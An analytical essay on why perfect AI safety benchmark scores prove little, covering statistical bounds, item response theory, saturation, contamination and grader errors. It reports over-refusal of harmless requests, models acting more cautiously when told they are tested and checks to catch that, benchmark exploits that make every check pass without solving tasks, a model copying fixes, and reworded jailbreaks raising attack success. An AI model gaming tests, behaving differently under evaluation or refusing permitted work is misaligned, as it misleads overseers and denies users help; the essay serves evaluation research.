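Safety engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, when Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether testing could establish the extremely low failure rates expected of critical software. In Littlewood and Strigini (2011), *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they traced the paper to requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours of operation. That target is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

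They modeled a program that fails at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer who knows nothing about that rate in advance, the probability that the program will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer would need to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine, to get an even chance of a billion more. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total testing time. By similar reasoning, if 720 attacks have all failed, someone with no prior information has roughly even odds that the next 720 will all fail too.

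Starting with some confidence in the program makes the target easier to reach, but most of the final confidence then comes from that starting belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants even odds that the program will last a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand, must essentially believe the conclusion before the test begins.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't remove the difficulty. In the testing of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. The total testing time was 22 times the estimate at the earlier point and 70 times the estimate at the later one. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, so further testing finds rarer faults, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each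 caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Adding a second safeguard helps, but developers can't just multiply the two failure rates to get the combined rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because an input that makes one version fail is more likely to be difficult for the others. Anthropic describes the two layers of auto mode as failing independently. They do different jobs, which should help, but only testing them together can show how often the same attack gets past both.

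### Estimating failures too rare to count

Testers can learn more from the same number of prompts if they record how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behavior. A query that produces a refusal today might have a 0.1% chance of producing dangerous instructions each time someone sends it. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and users send each one once, the chance of at least one bad response is:

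1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to predict how high those probabilities will go. They transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a deployment much larger than the test.

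In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. These misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. When the researchers forecast the risk from the single most dangerous query across a wider range of test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword, as a stand-in for a useful answer. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse tests considered only attackers who don't adapt.

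*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a similar approach on 7,725 queries, which were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. Estimates from 30% of the queries closely predicted the chance of finding a query above a given danger level in the other 70%.

Another option is to make failures common enough to measure, then work backward to the original failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) illustrates this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, trained to compare two secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. In 2,000 runs, both the original model and the retrained one typically had no failures, so the test couldn't show whether the extra training had helped. Telling the two apart by counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand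 runs.

The method compares the probabilities that the original model and the safety-retrained model assign to each next word or word fragment. It then shifts those probabilities in the opposite direction from the safety training, past the original model, until failures become frequent. At one setting, 1,024 runs produced 124 failures. The probabilities behind those failures show how fast the failure rate is changing, and the method uses this to estimate the much lower rate in the retrained model. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 graded runs, plus a set of runs that needed no grading.

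In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They pause its responses partway through and put more of the remaining budget into those that seem likely to end in a failure.

Most of these methods require access to the model's internal signals or its full word probabilities, so customers of a closed commercial product can't use them. The developer has that access and could often publish an estimated failure rate where it now publishes a zero. But even a good estimate for known prompts doesn't cover attacks that nobody has tried.

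### Missing margins of error

Anyone who knows the number of independent trials can apply the rule of three, yet benchmark papers seldom report uncertainty of any kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their test items, and for most of the rest, even a correctly calculated bound would have an unclear meaning. These are academic papers, mostly about abilities rather than safety, so the 16% can't be applied directly to companies' system cards.

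Anthropic's July card gives some margins of error. In its tests on election misuse, Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of multi-turn conversations, "± 4%." The card lists no margin beside the 100% score for refusing 300 harmful single-turn requests, but zero failures on 300 independent prompts would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. The most common textbook formula for a margin of error doesn't help here because it gives ±0 whenever the score is exactly 0% or 100%.

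*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) handles the problem better by reporting zero errors as a range. In its test of grade-school mathematics, with an evaluation size of one million, some models made no errors on some question templates, and the paper gives their error rate as 0 to 0.00053%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends that safety testers also fix the number of attempts in advance and report results at that number, so that readers don't mistake a zero after one attempt for a zero after 200.

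## What can a test no longer show once everyone passes it?

The rule of three weights every clean trial equally. That works for putting an upper bound on one system's failure rate, but comparing two systems requires items that at least one of them fails. If both pass all 500 prompts, the test gives no reason to prefer either. Psychologists who design exams for people identified this ceiling effect long ago, and their methods can measure how much information a test loses to it.

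### How much one item can reveal

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, using the full table of who passed what. In AI safety testing, the test-takers are AI models, the questions are prompts, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. In the two-parameter version, a system with ability θ passes an item with probability:

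P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a system has an even chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The information that the item carries about a system's ability is:

a²P(1 − P)

An item provides the most information when P, the probability that a system passes it, is one half. With the item's discrimination parameter a set to 1, an item that a system passes half the time carries 0.25 units of information, and an item that it passes 99% of the time carries 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth as much.

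Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 items that the system passes half the time, the standard error is 0.2. With 100 items that it passes 99% of the time, the standard error is about 1, and testers would need more than 2,500 such items to reduce it to 0.2.

When P is close to 1, P(1 − P) nearly equals 1 − P, the chance of failure. So if a = 1, the total information a test gives about a very safe system is roughly the number of failures testers should expect. Thousands of extra prompts add little if the system almost never fails them.

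Maximum likelihood, the usual method of estimating ability, gives no finite estimate for a system that passes everything. It picks the ability that makes the observed results most probable, and a higher ability always makes a perfect record more probable. The test can show that the system's ability is probably above some level, but it can't set an upper limit. Analysts get a finite estimate by adding a prior, a starting assumption about how abilities are distributed, and that assumption then determines how high the estimate is.

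### Separating 67 near-perfect models

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. One was Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people. On it, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, where one unit is the standard deviation of the assumed distribution of abilities. Models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 could be nearly five units apart. Spagliardi and colleagues concluded that ability estimates can distinguish models whose raw scores look equally safe.

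Part of that difference is real. On 1,000 items, a score of 0.957 means 43 failures and a score of 0.999 means one, and chance can't explain a gap that large. But anyone who counts the failures can see this without item response theory. The method mostly widens the gaps between the highest-scoring models. On all six benchmarks, ranking the models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by raw score, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

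How far it stretches depends on a few failures and on the prior. A simplified test with 1,000 identical items, all with a = 1 and b = 0, gives these ability estimates:

| Failures in 1,000 | No prior | Prior with standard deviation 2 | Prior with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finite estimate | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 43 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

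The choice of prior barely changes the estimate for the system with 43 failures, but the estimate for the system with one failure ranges from 5.1 to 6.9. The gap between the two systems is 3.8 units without a prior and 2.1 with the narrow prior. An AI model graded the responses in Anthropic Red Team, and a single grading mistake could turn one failure into none.

Spagliardi and colleagues used the narrow prior, which pulls high estimates down, so the prior can't have created their wide spread. Their gap of 4.87 is larger than identical items would produce with that prior, and the excess must come from differences in the items' difficulty and discrimination. They estimated both from models' results on the same benchmark, so if only one or two models failed an item, its estimated difficulty depends on one or two responses.

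In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked how stable such estimates are. They split their models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first. Without priors on the item values, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Adding priors raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Estimates from near-perfect models are still useful, but a ranking among models with one, two or three failures needs wide margins of error.

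Spagliardi and colleagues also found that a small part of a test suite can rank models much as the full suite does. Their adaptive method gives each model the most informative item for its current estimated ability, then updates the estimate and picks another. On Anthropic Red Team, 51 of the 1,000 items produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. On AIR-Bench 2024, which covers 314 risk categories, 6 of 5,694 items did as well. A large suite can therefore be much less useful for comparing systems than its size suggests.

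Near-perfect scores on one benchmark also don't carry over to every other. No model scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024.

### A high score on which kind of safety?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, including two senior authors at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks to test whether a single underlying ability could explain the results. One factor accounted for 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, accounted for 77%. Some of their statistical criteria favored two factors and others three, but all ruled out a single "safety" ability.

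How readily a model refuses requests matters most when interpreting a perfect score. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.89. Scores on both tests correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A model can therefore raise its refusal score toward 100% by refusing more requests of every kind. A buyer who sees a perfect refusal score should also ask how often the model refuses harmless requests.

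The study also shows that whether a test is saturated depends on which models take it. The researchers tested models ranging from a billion parameters to about a trillion. Removing unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result cut the suite only from 5,255 items to 5,067. Most items still separated some of these models from others, even if the best models pass nearly all of them.

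Saturation also weakens one check for suspicious results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution because they were being evaluated, then looked for improbable patterns, such as failures on easy items alongside passes on hard ones. They set the threshold so that the check would also flag 10% of ordinary models. The check flagged 90% of runs when the models applied the extra caution only to their weakest category of harm and 97% when they applied it only after a trigger phrase, but just 35% when they applied it to every item. A perfect score contains no failures that could form such a pattern, which leaves the check almost nothing to detect.

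A second check compared each model's ability on 40 items with its earlier record. It caught 84% of the runs in which the model had been cautious throughout, and the two checks together caught 94–97% of all runs. The second check should also be less effective when a model passes nearly every item. It flags a change only if 40 items can measure it reliably at that level of ability, and they measure ability poorly when nearly all of them are passed. The researchers tested models that had been told to be cautious, and they warned that models trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

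### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks, mostly tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone has reached. They call it stagnated when the models are indistinguishable but well short of the benchmark's limit.

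To measure this, they take the gap between the best model's score, s₁, and the fifth-best model's score, s₅, and divide it by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The saturation index, e^(−R²), runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the top models' scores are close together. It measures only how close the scores are, so a benchmark where these models all score low can also get a high value.

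Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), including 14 at 0.9 or above. These counts depend heavily on one choice in the formula. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. For a benchmark with 1,000 items, a top score of 99% and a fifth-best score of 97.5%, their formula gives an index of 0.81, which is high. Using n instead gives 0.001, which is very low. When they made this change across their data, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks remained in the same category. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

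Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. In a combined analysis, age and test size predicted saturation most consistently. The effect of size is partly built into the saturation index, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores.

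Keeping test items secret guards against contamination, one cause of high scores, but Akhtar and colleagues found similar levels of saturation in public and private benchmarks. They compared only 4 private benchmarks with 56 public ones, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from secrecy. Benchmarks curated by experts appeared to saturate more slowly than others of similar age.

Akhtar and colleagues don't treat saturation as bad in itself. Top scores may mean that models have mastered a task, if the test is a valid measure of it, or they may hide real differences between models, if the test is too small or too shallow. The saturation index doesn't distinguish between these cases.

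### Harder tests, similar scores

Developers can respond by writing harder items, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. On its standard suite of harmful single-turn requests in seven languages, Opus 4.6 responded safely 99.64% of the time and Opus 4.5 99.69%. Anthropic decided that these tests were too saturated to reveal much about changes in behavior. It then used AI to generate 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts in English, compared with about 6,000 handwritten prompts in the standard suites. The new harmful requests disguised the user's intent. For example, an open request for a scheme to recruit vulnerable teenagers into sex work was reworded to describe the scheme as offering them housing and jobs. The new harmless requests came with elaborate justifications or academic framing.

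The standard results for English alone make the fairest comparison with the harder suites:

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, standard | Harmful requests handled safely, harder | Harmless requests refused, standard | Harmless requests refused, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
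| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

The harder harmful requests were barely more difficult for the models than the standard ones. Opus 4.6 scored slightly better on the harder requests, and the gap between the best and worst models was 0.88 percentage points on both suites. The harder suites left out high-yield explosives, so the topics don't match exactly. Anthropic took the result as evidence that its models perform well even when users hide their intent, but the requests may not have hidden that intent well enough to test this.

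The larger suite had more statistical power. A 0.82% failure rate on 70,000 prompts is about 570 failures, enough for Anthropic to find a statistically significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. But the difference was only a tenth of a percentage point, and Anthropic's reviewers saw no meaningful difference in safety when they examined the responses.

The harder harmless requests revealed much more. Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.04% of the standard requests, which tied for the best result, but it refused 8.50% of the harder ones, by far the worst result. It tended to treat a detailed explanation as a sign of deception. In one case, a user claiming to be a medical student described an upcoming presentation at length and asked about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 refused and Opus 4.6 answered. The standard suite missed this weakness because its prompts seldom triggered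 it. For Opus 4.6, though, even the harder suite was saturated from the start.

Longer conversations can also expose failures that single prompts miss. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported a 100% safe response rate on harmful single-turn requests about child safety. In multi-turn conversations, where a simulated user could steer the discussion gradually, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of the time when it ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the figure was 99%. The results were weaker partly because the model readily accepted innocent explanations for requests.

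Without a system prompt, the five models in that comparison all scored between 86% and 89%, with margins of error of 3 to 5 points. The multi-turn test looks stagnated, in Akhtar and colleagues' terms, because scores still have plenty of room to rise but the test can't show which of these models is safest.

Scores in different system cards may not be comparable, because developers keep revising their tests. Opus 4.6 responded safely to 99.64% of harmful single-turn requests in February and Opus 5 to 96.34% in July, but Anthropic had updated the test in between. The relevant comparison for Opus 5 is Opus 4.8, which scored 97.46% on the July version. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with Mythos 5's.

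### When a top score is bad news

Developers also test whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are meant to rule the danger out by using tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity itself. A model that genuinely can't do the tasks presumably can't do the activity either. But if a model completes them all, the tests can't show whether it is dangerous.

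A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. Readers mostly want the lower limit from a test of resistance to attack, because they need to know that the model is good enough. But when a model passes everything on a test of dangerous capability, readers lose the upper limit they wanted on what it can do.

This happened with Opus 4.6. The model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic announced that the model had saturated all its current cyber evaluations and that it could no longer use them to track progress. (It included CyberGym in that description, although the model had scored only 66% there.)

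Anthropic had a similar problem in judging whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It had decided in advance that scores below a certain level would clearly rule this out, but the model roughly reached that level. Anthropic then relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job with the supporting software available then or soon, but some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful software. Anthropic also prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that its safety case would depend less on this judgment.

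Another response is to assume that a model is dangerous and add safeguards. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to be fully confident whether a model had crossed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers meaningful help with known weapons. It treated Opus 5 as having crossed that threshold and applied the matching safeguards. If the safeguards work, this removes the need for a precise answer. Anthropic still has to argue that its models fall below the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. In September, it made that judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty."

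### Accept the property or replace the test

In response to the Opus 4.6 results, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if a model passes every quantitative test for some property, its developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. He thought releasing Opus 4.6 was probably fine, but he worried that the same procedure might not stop the release of a later model that was too dangerous.

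For tests meant to rule out danger, a developer can reasonably choose the second option, since the tasks were always easier than the real thing. But the developer then has to replace the test or explain why the remaining evidence is good enough. A survey of 16 employees is weak evidence, because they work for the company that wants to release the model and have to guess what the model could do with better software.

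If a developer dismisses a top score on a hacking test because the tasks were too easy, it should also ask whether its refusal test was too easy before presenting a score of 99% or 100% as evidence of safety.

Anthropic says the saturated tests in its standard refusal suites still help it find clear regressions, where a new version behaves worse than an earlier one. Item response theory supports this, because the information an item provides depends on the system taking the test. Prompts that reveal little about a good model can therefore be informative about one that has deteriorated. If a model's pass rate falls from 99% to 90%, each item provides about nine times as much information.

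On 6,000 independent prompts, a model with a 99.64% pass rate would fail about 22. A new version with a 98% pass rate would fail about 120, and the developer would notice immediately. A new version with a 99.5% pass rate would fail about 30, and an increase that small could easily be chance.

Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless requests. It traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it in later training. The test suite caught this problem during training even though every finished model scores above 99% on it. That is a good reason for a developer to keep running the suite, but a clean result is evidence only that the new version hasn't become much worse at handling the kinds of request that earlier versions already handled well.

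## How can a system score perfectly without being safe?

A test that every system passes may be sound but too easy. Perfect scores can also come from faults that would let an unsafe system pass. The training data may have included the test items, the scoring may give full marks for refusing everything, the grader may miss violations, or the system may behave better when it detects a test. Each fault needs its own check, since a test that passes one check can still fail another.

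### How test items leak

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers publish a test suite so that others can use it, developers collect training text from the internet, and the prompts end up in the training data. Test and training data can also share a source. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a training set meant to teach models psychologically informed refusals. The set contained 37 of the 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench because both drew on public safety datasets.

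Keeping the items secret prevents less than you might expect. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five kinds of contamination by what reaches the system:

| Kind | What reaches the system | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, even paraphrased or translated | Keeping the item out of training data |
| Derivative | The source material behind the item | Checking where that material came from |
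| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Using events from after training ended |
| Distributional | Many examples of the same pattern | Altering the items or generating new ones |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test | Isolating the system and reviewing what it did |

A private test suite rules out only training on the test scenarios themselves. Even with Trajectory Labs' held-out scenarios, the Claude models may have learned similar attack patterns from public examples. Developers should want their models to resist familiar attacks, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but it becomes one when someone presents the score as a measure of resistance to attacks in general.

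The best way to expose contamination is to write new test items with the same subject, style and difficulty as the old ones and compare a system's scores on the two sets. A system that memorized the old items should do worse on the new ones, while a system that has the ability being tested should do about equally well on both. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2024 study of math word problems in which high-scoring models often failed once researchers changed the names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. They recommend choosing the alterations before scoring and publishing both results with margins of error.

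Even a small drop on new test items can be informative after a perfect score on old ones. If a system passes all 100 old items and fails five of 100 new ones, all five failures would land in the new set by chance only about 3% of the time. The drop doesn't show the cause, since the new items may be harder.

Few publishers give readers enough information to rule out contamination. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine model developers' documents and evaluation papers, and found none that addressed all five kinds of contamination. The coders often disagreed about when a category applied, so the audit only roughly measures how much publishers disclose.

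### Why OpenAI dropped a coding benchmark

The best-documented case of contamination comes from a capability test, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of hidden checks. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software engineers reviewed the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

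Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, didn't consistently solve. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the checks or the description. Some checks rejected working code because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. Yet a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that was in the software's release notes but not in the task description.

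OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For certain tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

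The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were so flawed that they were nearly impossible to pass honestly, so a model with no inside knowledge should struggle to score above 84%. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence of contamination or cheating.

Refusal tests can also mislabel a few harmless prompts as harmful. A careful model should answer those prompts, so a model that refuses 100% of the prompts labeled harmful has either learned the test's labels or is refusing too much.

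### Passing without doing the task

A system can also get a perfect score by exploiting flaws in the benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that searches agent benchmarks for such flaws. The tool achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing and other computer use without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code made every check report a pass.

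An earlier round of the Berkeley work had similar results. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported scores of 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth.

These were all capability tests, and the researchers set out to break them. They showed that a system could get a perfect score without doing any of the work, but not how often published scores were obtained that way. There is at least one real example, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. According to Wang and colleagues, its reported score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' own history.

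Many of the weaknesses can be repaired. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, Wang and colleagues repeatedly used BenchJack to find and patch exploits. The share of exploitable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and two of the benchmarks had none left within three rounds.

Safety tests for agents can use similar environments, with a program that checks the result for harm. A score of zero means little if the agent could have changed what the program checked. Testers should therefore keep the scoring program and the logs out of the agent's reach. They should also read the record of the agent's actions, because a safe action and a corrupted check can produce the same final score.

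### What happens to safety scores on new prompts

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that rewording AdvBench requests to remove openly alarming language raised the average attack success rate across ten models from 3.86% to 87.54%. Many models had apparently learned to refuse alarming wording more reliably than the harm behind it. The result depends on how well the rewording preserved that harm, and on an AI grader. Anthropic's own disguised requests barely changed the score of Claude Opus 4.6, so such a large drop in safety scores isn't inevitable.

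Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. Refusing all 520 is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than refusing 520 distinct prompts would be.

Safety filters, which screen requests before they reach a model, can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. A buyer choosing between these two filters by their results on public prompts would have picked the one that did worse on new prompts.

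The two sets weren't closely matched. About 500 of the public prompts were ordinary harmless conversations, while nearly all the new ones were harmful. This doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop, because Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only around a third of the harmful new ones. But the prompts also differed in style. Many public ones were blunt, while the new ones were disguised as plausible professional requests. Young acknowledges that this difference could explain the gap, and that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

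In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a more controlled test on detectors that read a model's internal activity to spot malicious prompts. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The score was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the same datasets as the training data. When Fomin left one entire dataset out of training at a time and then tested on it, the score fell to 0.912, so the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from about 0.3% to 8.8%.

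The likely reason is that the detector partly learned to recognize where a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing the source was often enough to classify the prompt correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. The largest drop in accuracy, 25.4 percentage points, came on a dataset split evenly between malicious and harmless prompts, so the problem wasn't limited to one-sided datasets. A vendor can therefore truthfully describe test prompts as "held out" even though the detector has trained on thousands of very similar ones.

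Safety training can make a model less safe on unfamiliar requests. The model in *PsychoSafe* refused 59.0% of unsafe requests on a separate test before its specialized training and only 17.0% afterward. The paper suggests that the model treated those requests as outside the scope of what it had learned.

Some public tests are still useful, though. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' scores on existing fixed tests with their scores on newly generated prompts. The correlation was about 0.68 for a test called WildGuard, but practically zero for LlamaGuard-1. Comparisons with a fresh test can show which older ones are still worth running.

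### Full marks for refusing everything

If a test contains only harmful requests, the easiest way to get a perfect score is to refuse them all without reading them. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists τ-bench, a capability test, among the benchmarks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Doing nothing should work even better on a safety test, because an idle agent leaks no data and deletes no files.

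A quick check is to run the same test on a program that refuses every request or takes no action. If that program scores 100%, another system's 100% is uninformative unless the publisher also reports how well that system handles legitimate work.

Real models can come fairly close to this. In *SSP-Bench*, the Qwen 3.5 models had safety scores of 98–99% but complied with only 78–84% of harmless requests. A buyer who saw only the first figure wouldn't know that these models turned away about one harmless request in five. (The requests were chosen to sit near the boundary, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.)

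A change that makes a model refuse more unsafe requests can also make it refuse more safe ones. In *PsychoSafe*, adding special instructions to the original model raised its refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on unsafe requests and from 13.2% to 24.0% on safe ones. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026. In tests on cyber-related coding, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

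Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index meant to capture this trade-off in a single score. The index tests models on harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. It combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals.

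The formula for a composite score determines how heavily it penalizes indiscriminate refusal. Suppose a weighted average counts refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 67 out of 100. A second model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score 93, and a third that refuses 95% and answers 98% would score 96. The third model scores highest even though it fails to refuse five times as many harmful requests as the second. That might suit a general office assistant but not a service used by children, so buyers should look at both rates as well as the composite.

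Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, leaving out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. It tested closed models through their developers' own services and open models without separate safety filters, because a determined user could reach each kind of model that way. A closed model's score may therefore partly reflect the filters around it, so the index compares products more than the underlying models.

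### Graders that miss violations

Suppose a system violates its policy on 5% of items, and the grader misses 90% of violations but never flags a safe response. Each item has a 0.5% chance of producing a recorded failure, so the probability of a perfect score on 100 independent items is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. If the grader caught every violation, the probability would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

More items help if the grader catches at least some violations. With 500 items, the chance of a perfect score falls to 8%. But the rule of three only bounds the rate of recorded failures, which is at most about 3% when there are none in 100 items. If the grader catches only a tenth of violations, the upper bound on the actual violation rate is about 30%.

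A 90% miss rate may sound far-fetched, but one AI grader has done worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human judgments on 596 responses. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the other three were small general-purpose chat models following written grading instructions. Gao's figures imply these counts:

| Grader | Harmful responses caught (of 270) | Harmless responses flagged (of 326) | Attack success rate it would report |
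|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 270 | 0 | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 3% |

All the graders scored the same responses, yet the reported attack success rate ranged from 3% to 53%. The smallest grader missed 94% of the harmful responses. Gao didn't tune the instructions and left leading commercial models for later work, so these miss rates shouldn't be applied to the graders that large developers use.

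Stronger graders make fewer mistakes, but their overall accuracy can be misleading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, against people on 100 responses the model had labeled safe and 100 it had labeled unsafe. The model agreed with people on 93% of the responses, and people labeled 112 of the 200 unsafe. These totals imply that the model mislabeled 13 unsafe responses as safe but only one safe response as unsafe.

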